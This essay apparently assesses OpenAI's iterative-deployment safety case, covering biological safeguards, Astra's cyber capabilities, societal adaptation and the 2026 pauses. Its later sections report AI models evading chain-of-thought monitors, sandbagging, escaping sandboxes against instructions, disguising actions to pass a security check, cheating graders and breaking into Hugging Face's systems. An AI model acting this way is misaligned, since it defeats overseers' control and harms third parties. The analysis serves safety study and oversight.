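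One clause allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

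There is a reasonable argument for this clause. Once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere without safeguards, people can misuse it there, and strict safeguards at OpenAI mostly get in the way of legitimate users. The clause could still lead to a race to the bottom, though it guards against one to some extent. Two companies that both followed it could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But if a third company with no such rule had very weak safeguards, both could weaken theirs to just above that level. The main limit on OpenAI would then be its own judgment, made under competitive pressure, that the overall risk had not risen.

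### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025. The product can browse websites, run code and use a person's files and email to complete a task. It was the first product that OpenAI classed as High for biological risk (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the release, explains that earlier models were already very close to the threshold. Each recent improvement looked minor on its own, but the company believed that several together could move a model past it. This approach to gradual progress is sensible because a developer that compared each model only with the last might never notice that it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI has since treated other models as crossing a threshold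 when it could not rule this out. It describes this practice in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with new laws in California and the European Union.

The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave the agent ten very hard questions that mainly required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%.

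Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, especially for people who already had laboratory experience. But it made mistakes that could set back someone with moderate experience by months. They were most concerned about persistent, resourceful novices.

### The safeguards and their test results

OpenAI worked with biosecurity experts to map how someone might use AI to make a biological weapon. It concluded that such a person would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. It then built safeguards meant to block individual answers and catch the people asking for them.

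| Safeguard | What it does | Result in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Teaches the model to refuse help with weapons and to give only general answers about research that others could misuse | Safe answers to 87.9% of experts' difficult prompts, and to 96.9% of a filtered set resembling real use |
| Topic classifier | Quickly identifies content about biology and passes it to the monitor | Caught 96.0% of biology content |
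| Reasoning monitor | Judges whether the content is dangerous and can block it | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content in a deliberately hard set |
| Account enforcement | Uses automated systems and human reviewers to find and ban people seeking to create a threat | Sent every active tester over two days to human reviewers, who banned their accounts |

OpenAI also set up a team to fix newly discovered weaknesses quickly and invited selected researchers to look for them. It restricted access to the model's weights, so that nobody could steal a version without the safeguards. OpenAI designed the system to err on the side of blocking too much. On a hard test set, about a third of the content the monitor flagged was acceptable.

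The classifier and the monitor work as a single layer in one respect. As OpenAI describes the system, the monitor examines only what the classifier passes on, so dangerous content gets through if either one misses it. On the reported figures, the pair would catch 0.960 × 0.838 = 80.4% of dangerous content, slightly less than the 83.8% the monitor would catch alone. The classifier presumably saves computing power, since the slower monitor doesn't have to process every conversation.

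If the pair's misses were independent of the model's own, the pair and the model would both fail on 0.121 × 0.196 = 2.4% of difficult prompts, or about one in 42. This is only a rough illustration, because OpenAI measured the rates on different test sets, some chosen to be unusually hard, and the system checks each conversation at several points. Still, it shows why account enforcement matters so much. At that rate, a person who needed 20 dangerous answers would have to make about 850 attempts, giving OpenAI hundreds of opportunities to notice.

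A shared weakness could let someone use a single technique on almost any request. They would not need hundreds of failed attempts, so OpenAI would have much less to notice. The company calls such a technique a universal jailbreak and made preventing universal jailbreaks the main focus of its safety work on the agent.

The safeguards could also fail together because they rely on the same scheme for sorting biological content by danger. OpenAI wrote the scheme and used it to train the model, build the monitor and identify suspicious accounts. If it puts a dangerous kind of request in the wrong category, all three safeguards may let the request through. OpenAI acknowledged that its policy has gray areas, but thought the scheme was more likely to block harmless questions than to allow harmful ones.

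FAR.AI, an outside research group that tested the agent for 40 hours, found that the safeguards shared a different weakness. They relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which made monitoring "a potential single point of failure". FAR.AI still found the agent more resistant to misuse than other models in comparable tests. Outside testers found several ways past the safeguards in early versions, and OpenAI reported fixing the serious ones.

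### Did the safeguards make failure survivable?

OpenAI also tested whether the safeguarded agent helped novices. Participants, many of them with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology, took two 60-minute quizzes about making dangerous biological agents. They used ordinary search engines for one quiz, and both search engines and ChatGPT agent for the other. On one subject, average scores were 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. On the other, they were 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it.

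This is good evidence against a large benefit in that setting, but OpenAI designed the study to detect only large effects, so it could easily have missed a modest one. An hour is also a poor substitute for the weeks or months of persistent use that OpenAI describes in its account of the danger. OpenAI called the exercise "not a perfect proxy" for real conditions.

OpenAI acknowledged that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release. It judged the remaining risk acceptable because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, people who looked for them might lose their accounts, and the company expected to learn of new ones and fix them. Its case that a failure would be survivable therefore also depends on conditions 2 and 4, because OpenAI has to notice the failure and respond before the person using the jailbreak succeeds. This is fairly plausible for biological weapons, which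 take a long time to make even with good instructions.

In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, called the High classification a "significant step". Stein-Perlman, however, objected in *ChatGPT Agent* that OpenAI had not said whether its security met the High standard and had said nothing about the risk that the agent was misaligned. The second omission is more serious for the longer argument about AGI, because every safeguard in the table above deals with a malicious person rather than a malicious model.

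OpenAI reported that it also treated GPT-5's main reasoning model as High capability in biology, so the safeguards extended beyond ChatGPT agent.

### Weaknesses that alignment methods share

When the danger is the model itself, the first layer is alignment training. Dung and Mai examined how independent the available methods are by asking which of seven conditions could make each of seven methods fail. The conditions include a model learning early in training to pretend to be aligned, a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and people finding it no easier to check an AI's work than to do it themselves.

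Three of the methods are easy to add to how companies already train language models. The first rewards answers that people prefer, the second replaces people's judgments with another AI's, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three were vulnerable to the same five conditions, so together they would be much closer to one safeguard than to three independent ones.

A sudden jump in capability was one of these shared weaknesses. People cannot reliably judge answers far beyond their own understanding, and an AI supervisor from the last generation may be too weak to judge the next. OpenAI's confidence in layered safeguards therefore depends partly on the continuous view, because smooth progress gives the layers a better chance of failing one at a time rather than several at once.

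Debate and representation engineering made a better pair because they clearly shared only one weakness. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, which should help to expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. The shared weakness, which affected six of the seven methods, was that a model might behave well in training and then apply what it had learned dangerously elsewhere. Debate also had most of the other weaknesses, but representation engineering had few of them.

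Dung and Mai present this as an exploratory analysis, and it should carry limited weight. They reasoned about the methods without running experiments, and a condition that could defeat a method may rarely do so. They also left out monitoring, testing and security, which make up much of OpenAI's safety work. OpenAI could fairly reply that isolating a model from the internet does not fail for the same reasons as training it to be honest. This is probably the strongest defense of its approach, because its layers differ in kind more than the seven training methods do. But very capable models could weaken even this defense, as OpenAI discovered a year later with Astra.

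### Astra at the Critical level

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in an unreleased model called Astra. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

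OpenAI announced stricter controls for its work on Astra, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access, and paused only the activities that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place.

This is arguably consistent with the framework's rule for Critical models, which ends the halt once OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards. But the 2025 framework gives examples of safeguards only for the High level, so OpenAI had to work out which safeguards the Critical level required when it already had a model that might need them. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewrite was still in progress, and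 two weeks later OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 threshold.

The rules led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, and to initially give only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cybersecurity functions. In tests designed to make it help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused a wider range of requests from accounts that seemed riskier. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

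OpenAI also had to guard against Astra acting without permission. That summer, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Astra was not involved, but Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the break-in, which implies that several layers of protection were missing from the test.

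The company then extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. This took a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of the amount needed to run the monitored models, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The goal was to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If they could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. A model that can attack computers by itself could do a lot of damage in an hour, whereas OpenAI could hope to catch a would-be bioterrorist over several weeks. For Astra's public release, OpenAI added monitors that could stop suspicious activity automatically.

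Astra also seemed better aligned than Sol. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of failures in such tests does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

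At the same time, the monitoring layer weakened. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over this reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes committed sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI had not seen it hide secret messages in ordinary text, and thought this probably limited evasion to tasks that needed little reasoning.

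OpenAI considers alignment the main protection against a misaligned model and monitoring an additional one. The 0.1% calculation assumes that these layers fail independently, but a badly misaligned model would have a reason to hide its reasoning, so the monitor would be most likely to miss the cases in which alignment had already failed. The calculation should therefore use the monitor's miss rate for a badly misaligned model instead of its miss rate for ordinary misbehavior by a well-behaved one. OpenAI's tests with a model that was trying to evade the monitors come much closer to measuring that rate, and in those tests Astra sometimes evaded them.

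## The November 2025 recommendations and society's time to adapt

By itself, OpenAI can meet only part of condition 4 (time to respond). It rolled back the flattering GPT-4o update in days, but it has much less influence over how long everyone else takes to adjust their laws, defenses and habits. Altman and the company described that adjustment quite differently during 2025.

### How the claim changed during 2025

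In *Reflections*, in January, Altman described gradual model releases as a way for a developer to give society time to adapt. His account of ChatGPT's launch suggests how hard this is to plan. OpenAI built ChatGPT as a demonstration after noticing that developers enjoyed talking to an existing model. Its staff had long expected something to set off an AI boom, but Altman wrote that they were surprised it was ChatGPT.

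In June, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that people are "capable of adapting to almost anything". Someone amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, he said, soon wonders when it will write a novel. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought people would find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. He also considered AI that could do a decade's research in a year, or even a month. This view is hard to reconcile with the January argument, because if people can adapt to almost anything at almost any speed, a developer has little reason to slow its releases for their sake. Altman's examples are also mostly about people getting used to AI, which doesn't necessarily make them safer.

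OpenAI was more guarded in *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November. It observed that computers had passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and that daily life had carried on much as before. It also called the gap between what AI could do and how most people used it "immense". Slow uptake gives society longer to prepare, but people who think of AI as a chatbot are probably not preparing for much beyond chatbots. In *Ten years* (2025), an anniversary post from the following month, OpenAI acknowledged that a decade is "not very long at all" by the standards of social change.

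### What OpenAI recommended

The November statement made five recommendations.

| Recommendation | What it involves | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | Agreeing on safety principles, sharing research and news of new risks, and reducing the pressure to race | OpenAI and its rivals together |
| Public oversight | Matching accountability to what AI can do | Governments |
| A resilience ecosystem | Building an equivalent of the cybersecurity field, with its software, standards, monitoring and emergency teams | Governments and industry |
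| Reporting on AI's effects | Measuring what AI does to the world, including to jobs | AI companies and governments |
| Individual empowerment | Letting adults use AI on their own terms, within broad limits, and making it as available as electricity | AI companies and society in general |

OpenAI could do its share of the reporting alone, as it did in October 2025 when it published estimates of how many users showed signs of distress. It could also give adults more freedom in its own products. The other three recommendations depend on rivals or governments, so the list is mostly about what OpenAI would like others to do with the time that gradual release gives them. None of the five has a deadline, and OpenAI did not offer to delay a release if rivals or governments failed to act.

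OpenAI's advice on oversight depends on which of two views of AI is correct. On the "normal technology" view, AI will spread like the printing press or the internet, slowly enough for people and ordinary policy to keep up. OpenAI thought the AI of late 2025 was roughly like this, and wanted almost all uses of it to face minimal new regulation and no "50-state patchwork" of laws. On the superintelligence view, AI will develop and spread faster than anything people have experienced. OpenAI doubted that typical regulation could do much in that case, and expected to have to work closely with several governments on dangers such as bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

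OpenAI did not say how to tell whether the normal technology view had stopped being true. This is a serious gap because a government that waited for proof of the superintelligence view would have very little time left to act.

### How societies adapt

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it spreads. The paper divides the path to harm into five steps. In the first two, someone develops a capability and other people get access to it. Adaptation acts on the other three, in which someone uses the capability dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the initial harm has wider effects.

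Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a weapons manufacturer's staff into giving away secrets. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its employees' contact details. It can make the attack less likely to work by training employees and limiting who can open sensitive files. It can limit the damage from a successful attack by keeping some false documents among the real ones, so a foreign buyer of the stolen documents cannot trust them. Bernardi and colleagues call these avoidance, defense and remedy.

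Gradual release slows the spread of a capability, but by this definition it is not itself adaptation. It makes people safer only if they use the extra time to adapt. For that reason, Bernardi and colleagues recommend combining staged release with measures such as incident reporting and funding for defenses. They describe adaptation as a repeated cycle in which people assess a risk, compare possible responses, carry one out, and measure whether it worked. This can be slow even when the harm is simple. Societies took decades to act against smoking after learning that it was harmful, and AI's role in causing harm is often much less direct.

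*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by Helen Toner, offers a way to estimate how much time society has. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when bad actors can get hold of it. Condition 4 holds for that ability if society can build adequate defenses before the buffer runs out.

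Falling costs shorten the time society has to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues report that the computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. The price of using AI has fallen too. In February 2025, Altman said the price of a given level of ability was falling about tenfold a year, and in November OpenAI called fortyfold a year a reasonable estimate for the last few years. The price of a task that costs $10,000 today would fall to $10 in three years at Altman's rate and in less than two at OpenAI's.

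OpenAI's releases can affect both when the buffer starts and when it ends. A public release lets defenders see what AI can do, so they may start work sooner. But as Mowshowitz observed, rivals can also learn from a released model, for example by training their own on its answers, and then the buffer ends sooner. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions, in an attempt to help defenders prepare without helping rivals catch up.

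Toner warned that the buffers might not be long enough. If several new dangers, economic disruption and a geopolitical crisis all arrived within a few years, she wrote, "I don't particularly like our chances". She also limited her argument to misuse. She was much less hopeful about adapting to machines more capable than people, because societies have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with such machines. OpenAI's claim that gradual release gives society time to adapt is not limited to misuse.

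### The case that adaptation can keep up

The best case for optimism is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that gave the normal technology view its name. They distinguish between what AI can do in a laboratory, the products people build with it, and the changes organizations make to how they work, which happen much more slowly than the other two. AI affects society mainly at this last stage, so even very fast progress in the laboratory could leave decades to adjust.

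Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to reorganize their buildings, production lines and workers' jobs. They expect AI to spread slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Hospitals adopted one tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and outside researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Failures like this make the next hospital more careful, and regulators and insurers add further delays.

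If they are right, condition 4 is largely met without intervention, since AI cannot change society faster than people adopt it. Governments should then concentrate on resilience instead of trying to keep AI from spreading. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a related point about how much effort such limits take. Limits on nuclear weapons have required treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and they were enforceable only because bombs depend on enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck once a capability can run on a laptop.

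This argument is strong for hospitals and factories, but weaker for people who don't need an institution's permission. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out. ChatGPT's users started relying on it for deeply personal advice within about a year, well before OpenAI had tests for the harm this could do. AI companies, which have the most to gain from AI that does research, can use their own models before anyone else has them.

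### How fast AI is moving

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

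If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about 10, in a year and about 100 over the two years of a US Congress. A law that took a whole Congress to pass would then apply to AI very different from the AI that existed when work on the law began.

The trend seems fairly robust. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, or about 11 days. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of task length also don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI than going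 from 30 minutes to five hours.

The trend's meaning outside METR's tests is less clear. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's data showed and 41 times longer than Google's.

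Time horizons measure how fast AI is improving at well-defined work, and they almost certainly overstate how fast society has to adapt. They are still relevant to dangers that consist of well-defined work, such as finding a flaw in a program.

### Software flaws found and fixed

Cybersecurity offers the best evidence on adaptation because people count both software flaws and their repairs. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, also provides a trial of Toner's idea in this field. It gave selected companies and open-source projects access to Anthropic's Mythos model so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had comparable tools.

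Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserved the count from May.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3.2 times |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 | 6.5 times |
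| No known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 | 3.0 times |
| Share with a fix | 6% | 12% | |

The backlog tripled in just over five months, even though fixes grew twice as fast as reports. In that time, Anthropic sent maintainers between six and seven new reports for every fix they released. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws the models had found, and Anthropic described this human review as the step that limits the whole process.

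VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is bleaker, counting only 217 flaws fixed, 15 of them since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the figure of 217 includes only flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may have encouraged its harsher reading.

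Neither figure measures how much danger remains. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the outside check, so some are wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed only six, all of low severity. Attackers also ignore most real flaws. VulnCheck had found attacks using two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credited to Anthropic, and Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported a similarly low rate for AI-found flaws in general. But a released fix protects only the people who install it.

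The count omits most of the repairs that large companies make to their own software, and these companies can respond faster. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, reported that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July monthly update and that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to install fixes. They also suggested that hurried fixes may have contributed to a series of technology outages in November, though there is little evidence for this so far.

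Even with these qualifications, the record is worrying for OpenAI's broader argument. OpenAI modeled its resilience ecosystem on cybersecurity, which has had decades to build standards, tools and emergency teams. Within a year of that recommendation, AI was finding possible flaws faster than people could check them. A field without that preparation would presumably do worse.

### Schools and Congress

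Schools can act quickly, but the two largest US districts, New York City and Los Angeles, were still deciding whether children should use generative AI at all almost four years after ChatGPT came out. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, about five weeks after its release, and lifted the block that May. In September 2026, *Education Week* reported that the city had banned students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all its students.

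A ban can be a sensible form of avoidance, and reversing one may show that a district is learning. But schools were slow to find out what works. In November 2026, *Education Week* described a Stanford review which found that only 52 of 1,686 papers on AI in schools could test cause and effect. Schools had been going through the adaptation cycle but doing little of its last step, measuring results. Their experience is weak evidence about catastrophic risks, since a poor homework policy is easy to reverse. But it suggests that good evidence about one generation of AI may arrive after the next is in use.

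Congress has been slower. When Lehane wrote in September 2026, the United States still had no mandatory national safety requirements for the most capable models, and he urged Congress to pass some before it adjourned. Congress can act on a narrower harm that voters recognize, as it did in May 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. That law came about seven and a half years after such fakes began to spread online.

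Some states passed AI safety laws even though there was no federal one. Lehane listed laws in California, New York and Illinois that OpenAI had supported, and hoped Congress would adopt them as a national baseline. One of the California bills he endorsed would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders under federal standards. Toner had given this defense as an example of how to use a buffer. She thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun in early 2025, when OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving such help. About a year and a half later, the California screening bill had reached the governor.

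OpenAI's own position also took time to change. In November 2025 it warned against different rules in every state, but ten months later Lehane wanted states to "fill the vacuum" until Congress acted. The two positions don't fully conflict, because the earlier one was mainly about ordinary uses of AI and the later one about a handful of leading developers. But a company that releases models gradually so that institutions can adapt should welcome their attempts to do so, and in 2025 OpenAI was asking many of them to hold back.

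On this evidence, condition 4 holds best when a single organization can make the decision and pay for it. It holds much less well when people have to check each case by hand, gather evidence or reach a political agreement. OpenAI cannot speed up most of that work, but it can decide whether to wait for it, as Alexander suggested in 2023.

### When gradual change is the danger

The danger discussed so far is change that comes too fast for people to respond. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose control of their future through changes slow enough for everyone to get used to, without any AI seizing power or even disobeying an instruction.

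Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reasons to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, each company or ministry gains by replacing people with it, and those reasons get weaker. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and often treat them worse. When people lose influence in one area, they can also lose it in another. For example, companies that depend on AI can lobby for rules that favor it, and a government that depends on those companies for revenue will find it hard to refuse.

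Mowshowitz raised a similar objection to OpenAI's March 2025 statement, which he thought rested on two unstated assumptions. The first was that AI would remain a "mere tool" that does what people direct it to do. He accepted that this was possible in theory, but expected competition to make it nearly impossible in practice, because companies will stop involving people who no longer contribute anything. The second was "economic normal", in which people's savings keep their value and they can still afford food and water. OpenAI expected the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. Mowshowitz pointed out that even a change that large could leave people in charge of the economy, but he did not think anyone could count on this.

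If these critics are right, more time would not be enough, because people would be slowly losing the power to carry out the adaptation cycle. This loss could look like successful adaptation while it was happening, since wealth would be rising and each new handover to AI would soon seem ordinary. Altman meant his line "wonders become routine" as reassurance. Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

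Narayanan and Kapoor answer the claim about competition most directly. They expect human work to consist increasingly of supervising AI, because companies liable for their AI's mistakes have good reason to keep it under control. Much depends on what supervision costs. Companies will choose to pay for a supervisor who catches expensive errors, but if the AI makes fewer errors than the supervisor, companies that drop supervision will tend to win unless the law forbids it. Bernardi and colleagues, who include loss of control to AI decision-makers among their examples, suggest such laws for high-stakes decisions, along with government powers to remove a harmful AI from an important role.

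Altman's answer in *The Gentle Singularity* was that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care much about machines, so they will keep finding things to do for one another. This may well protect some kinds of work, but people could earn a living by caring for and entertaining each other while AI made most of the important decisions. Broad access, which OpenAI had already defended as a way to decentralize power, goes further because people could use their own capable AI to defend their interests. But it would help less if people gave up control by delegating one decision after another.

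The comparison with oil also suggests some reason for hope, because Norway was an established democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one. A government does not have to turn against its citizens as soon as it needs less from them, and strong institutions can apparently outlast some of the conditions that produced them. But oil never made Norwegians' work unnecessary, so the precedent applies only in part.

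Slow change at least leaves time to notice what is happening, and Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people still have. OpenAI's proposal for regular reporting on AI's effects could do this if it included the share of national income that goes to workers, or the share of important decisions that AI makes without human review. Someone would also have to decide in advance what level of influence was too low, while people could still act on it. Neither Altman nor OpenAI proposed such a level in 2025.

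## The promise to change course and the pauses of 2026

In February 2023, OpenAI promised to change its deployment plans if the balance of upsides and downsides shifted, but it did not say what would count as a shift. In 2026, the company stopped work or withheld a model several times over safety concerns. These decisions are the best evidence of what leads it to change course.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What set it off |
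|---|---|---|
| Before July 20 | Staff access to a long-running research model | The model got around restrictions |
| Late July, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in, among other developments |
| From August | Parts of the work on Astra, and the largest planned training run | Astra's hacking ability, and a wish for more evidence of alignment |
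| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | An agent reached the internet |
| September 28 | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding instructions |

Only the stop on Astra work followed from a capability threshold OpenAI had already published. The other decisions were mostly responses to how models behaved before OpenAI released them.

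### The long-running model

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods, and at first allowed only limited internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model often kept trying when it ran into a restriction, whereas earlier models gave up and went back to the user.

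In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions asked participants to post theirs publicly. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then publishing its training method. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in a string of record-setting entries. The leak did no obvious harm, but OpenAI could not undo it.

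In another test, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, it disguised what it was doing and told the user that the disguise was meant to get past the check.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured these failures. Its safety controls also tended to check one action at a time, and a series of acceptable actions can add up to something the user would never have approved. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it, and let users see more of what the model was doing. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It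 restored limited access and several weeks later had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". This is partly right. Using the model revealed failures that testing had missed, and OpenAI could stop it because access was limited and staff were watching. Conditions 2, 3 and 4 held reasonably well. But OpenAI learned this without releasing the model to anyone outside the company. The case supports trying a model on a small scale first, which a company could do even if it never released anything.

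The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI did not report how many situations it replayed, what share of bad actions the safeguards caught, or how often they raised false alarms. The number of situations strongly affects how much a perfect result would show. If a monitor misses a fraction *m* of serious actions, and the cases are independent, the chance that it catches all of them in *n* cases is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *m* gives the highest miss rate reasonably consistent with a perfect result.

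| Serious actions replayed, all caught | Highest miss rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A "small set" probably belongs near the top of this table. OpenAI also knew about these failures when it designed the safeguards, so the replay could not show how well they would catch a new kind of failure. "Low in severity" was the company's own judgment. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out before it could run.

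OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) later described the company's monitoring more fully, including what it had been finding in internal use. But OpenAI drew its conclusion about iterative deployment on July 20, from the small replay. That same day, its investigators connected suspicious activity on its research network to a break-in at Hugging Face.

### A test that did the damage

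OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, and it reduced their safeguards to see what they could do. Most of the activity came from a research model meant only for internal use. Many copies of it worked as agents on separate tasks, and OpenAI had not allowed most of them to communicate or use the internet. They found ways to do both, shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, and then broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and Hugging Face's systems. According to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), thousands of agents got out of their sandboxes and hundreds took part in the attack.

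The agents were mostly trying to do well on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the test's 898 tasks, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve a task looked for the answer elsewhere. Most of them had already found the right answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so attacking another company did not improve their scores. OpenAI also found that similar cheating had become more common during an earlier training run, and that the training had reinforced it.

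OpenAI runs such tests to find out what safeguards a model needs before release. In the cycle it describes, testing is the safe step before the risky one, but in this case the test itself harmed a company that had no part in it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded more generally in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now emerging earlier, during development itself, and that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage them.

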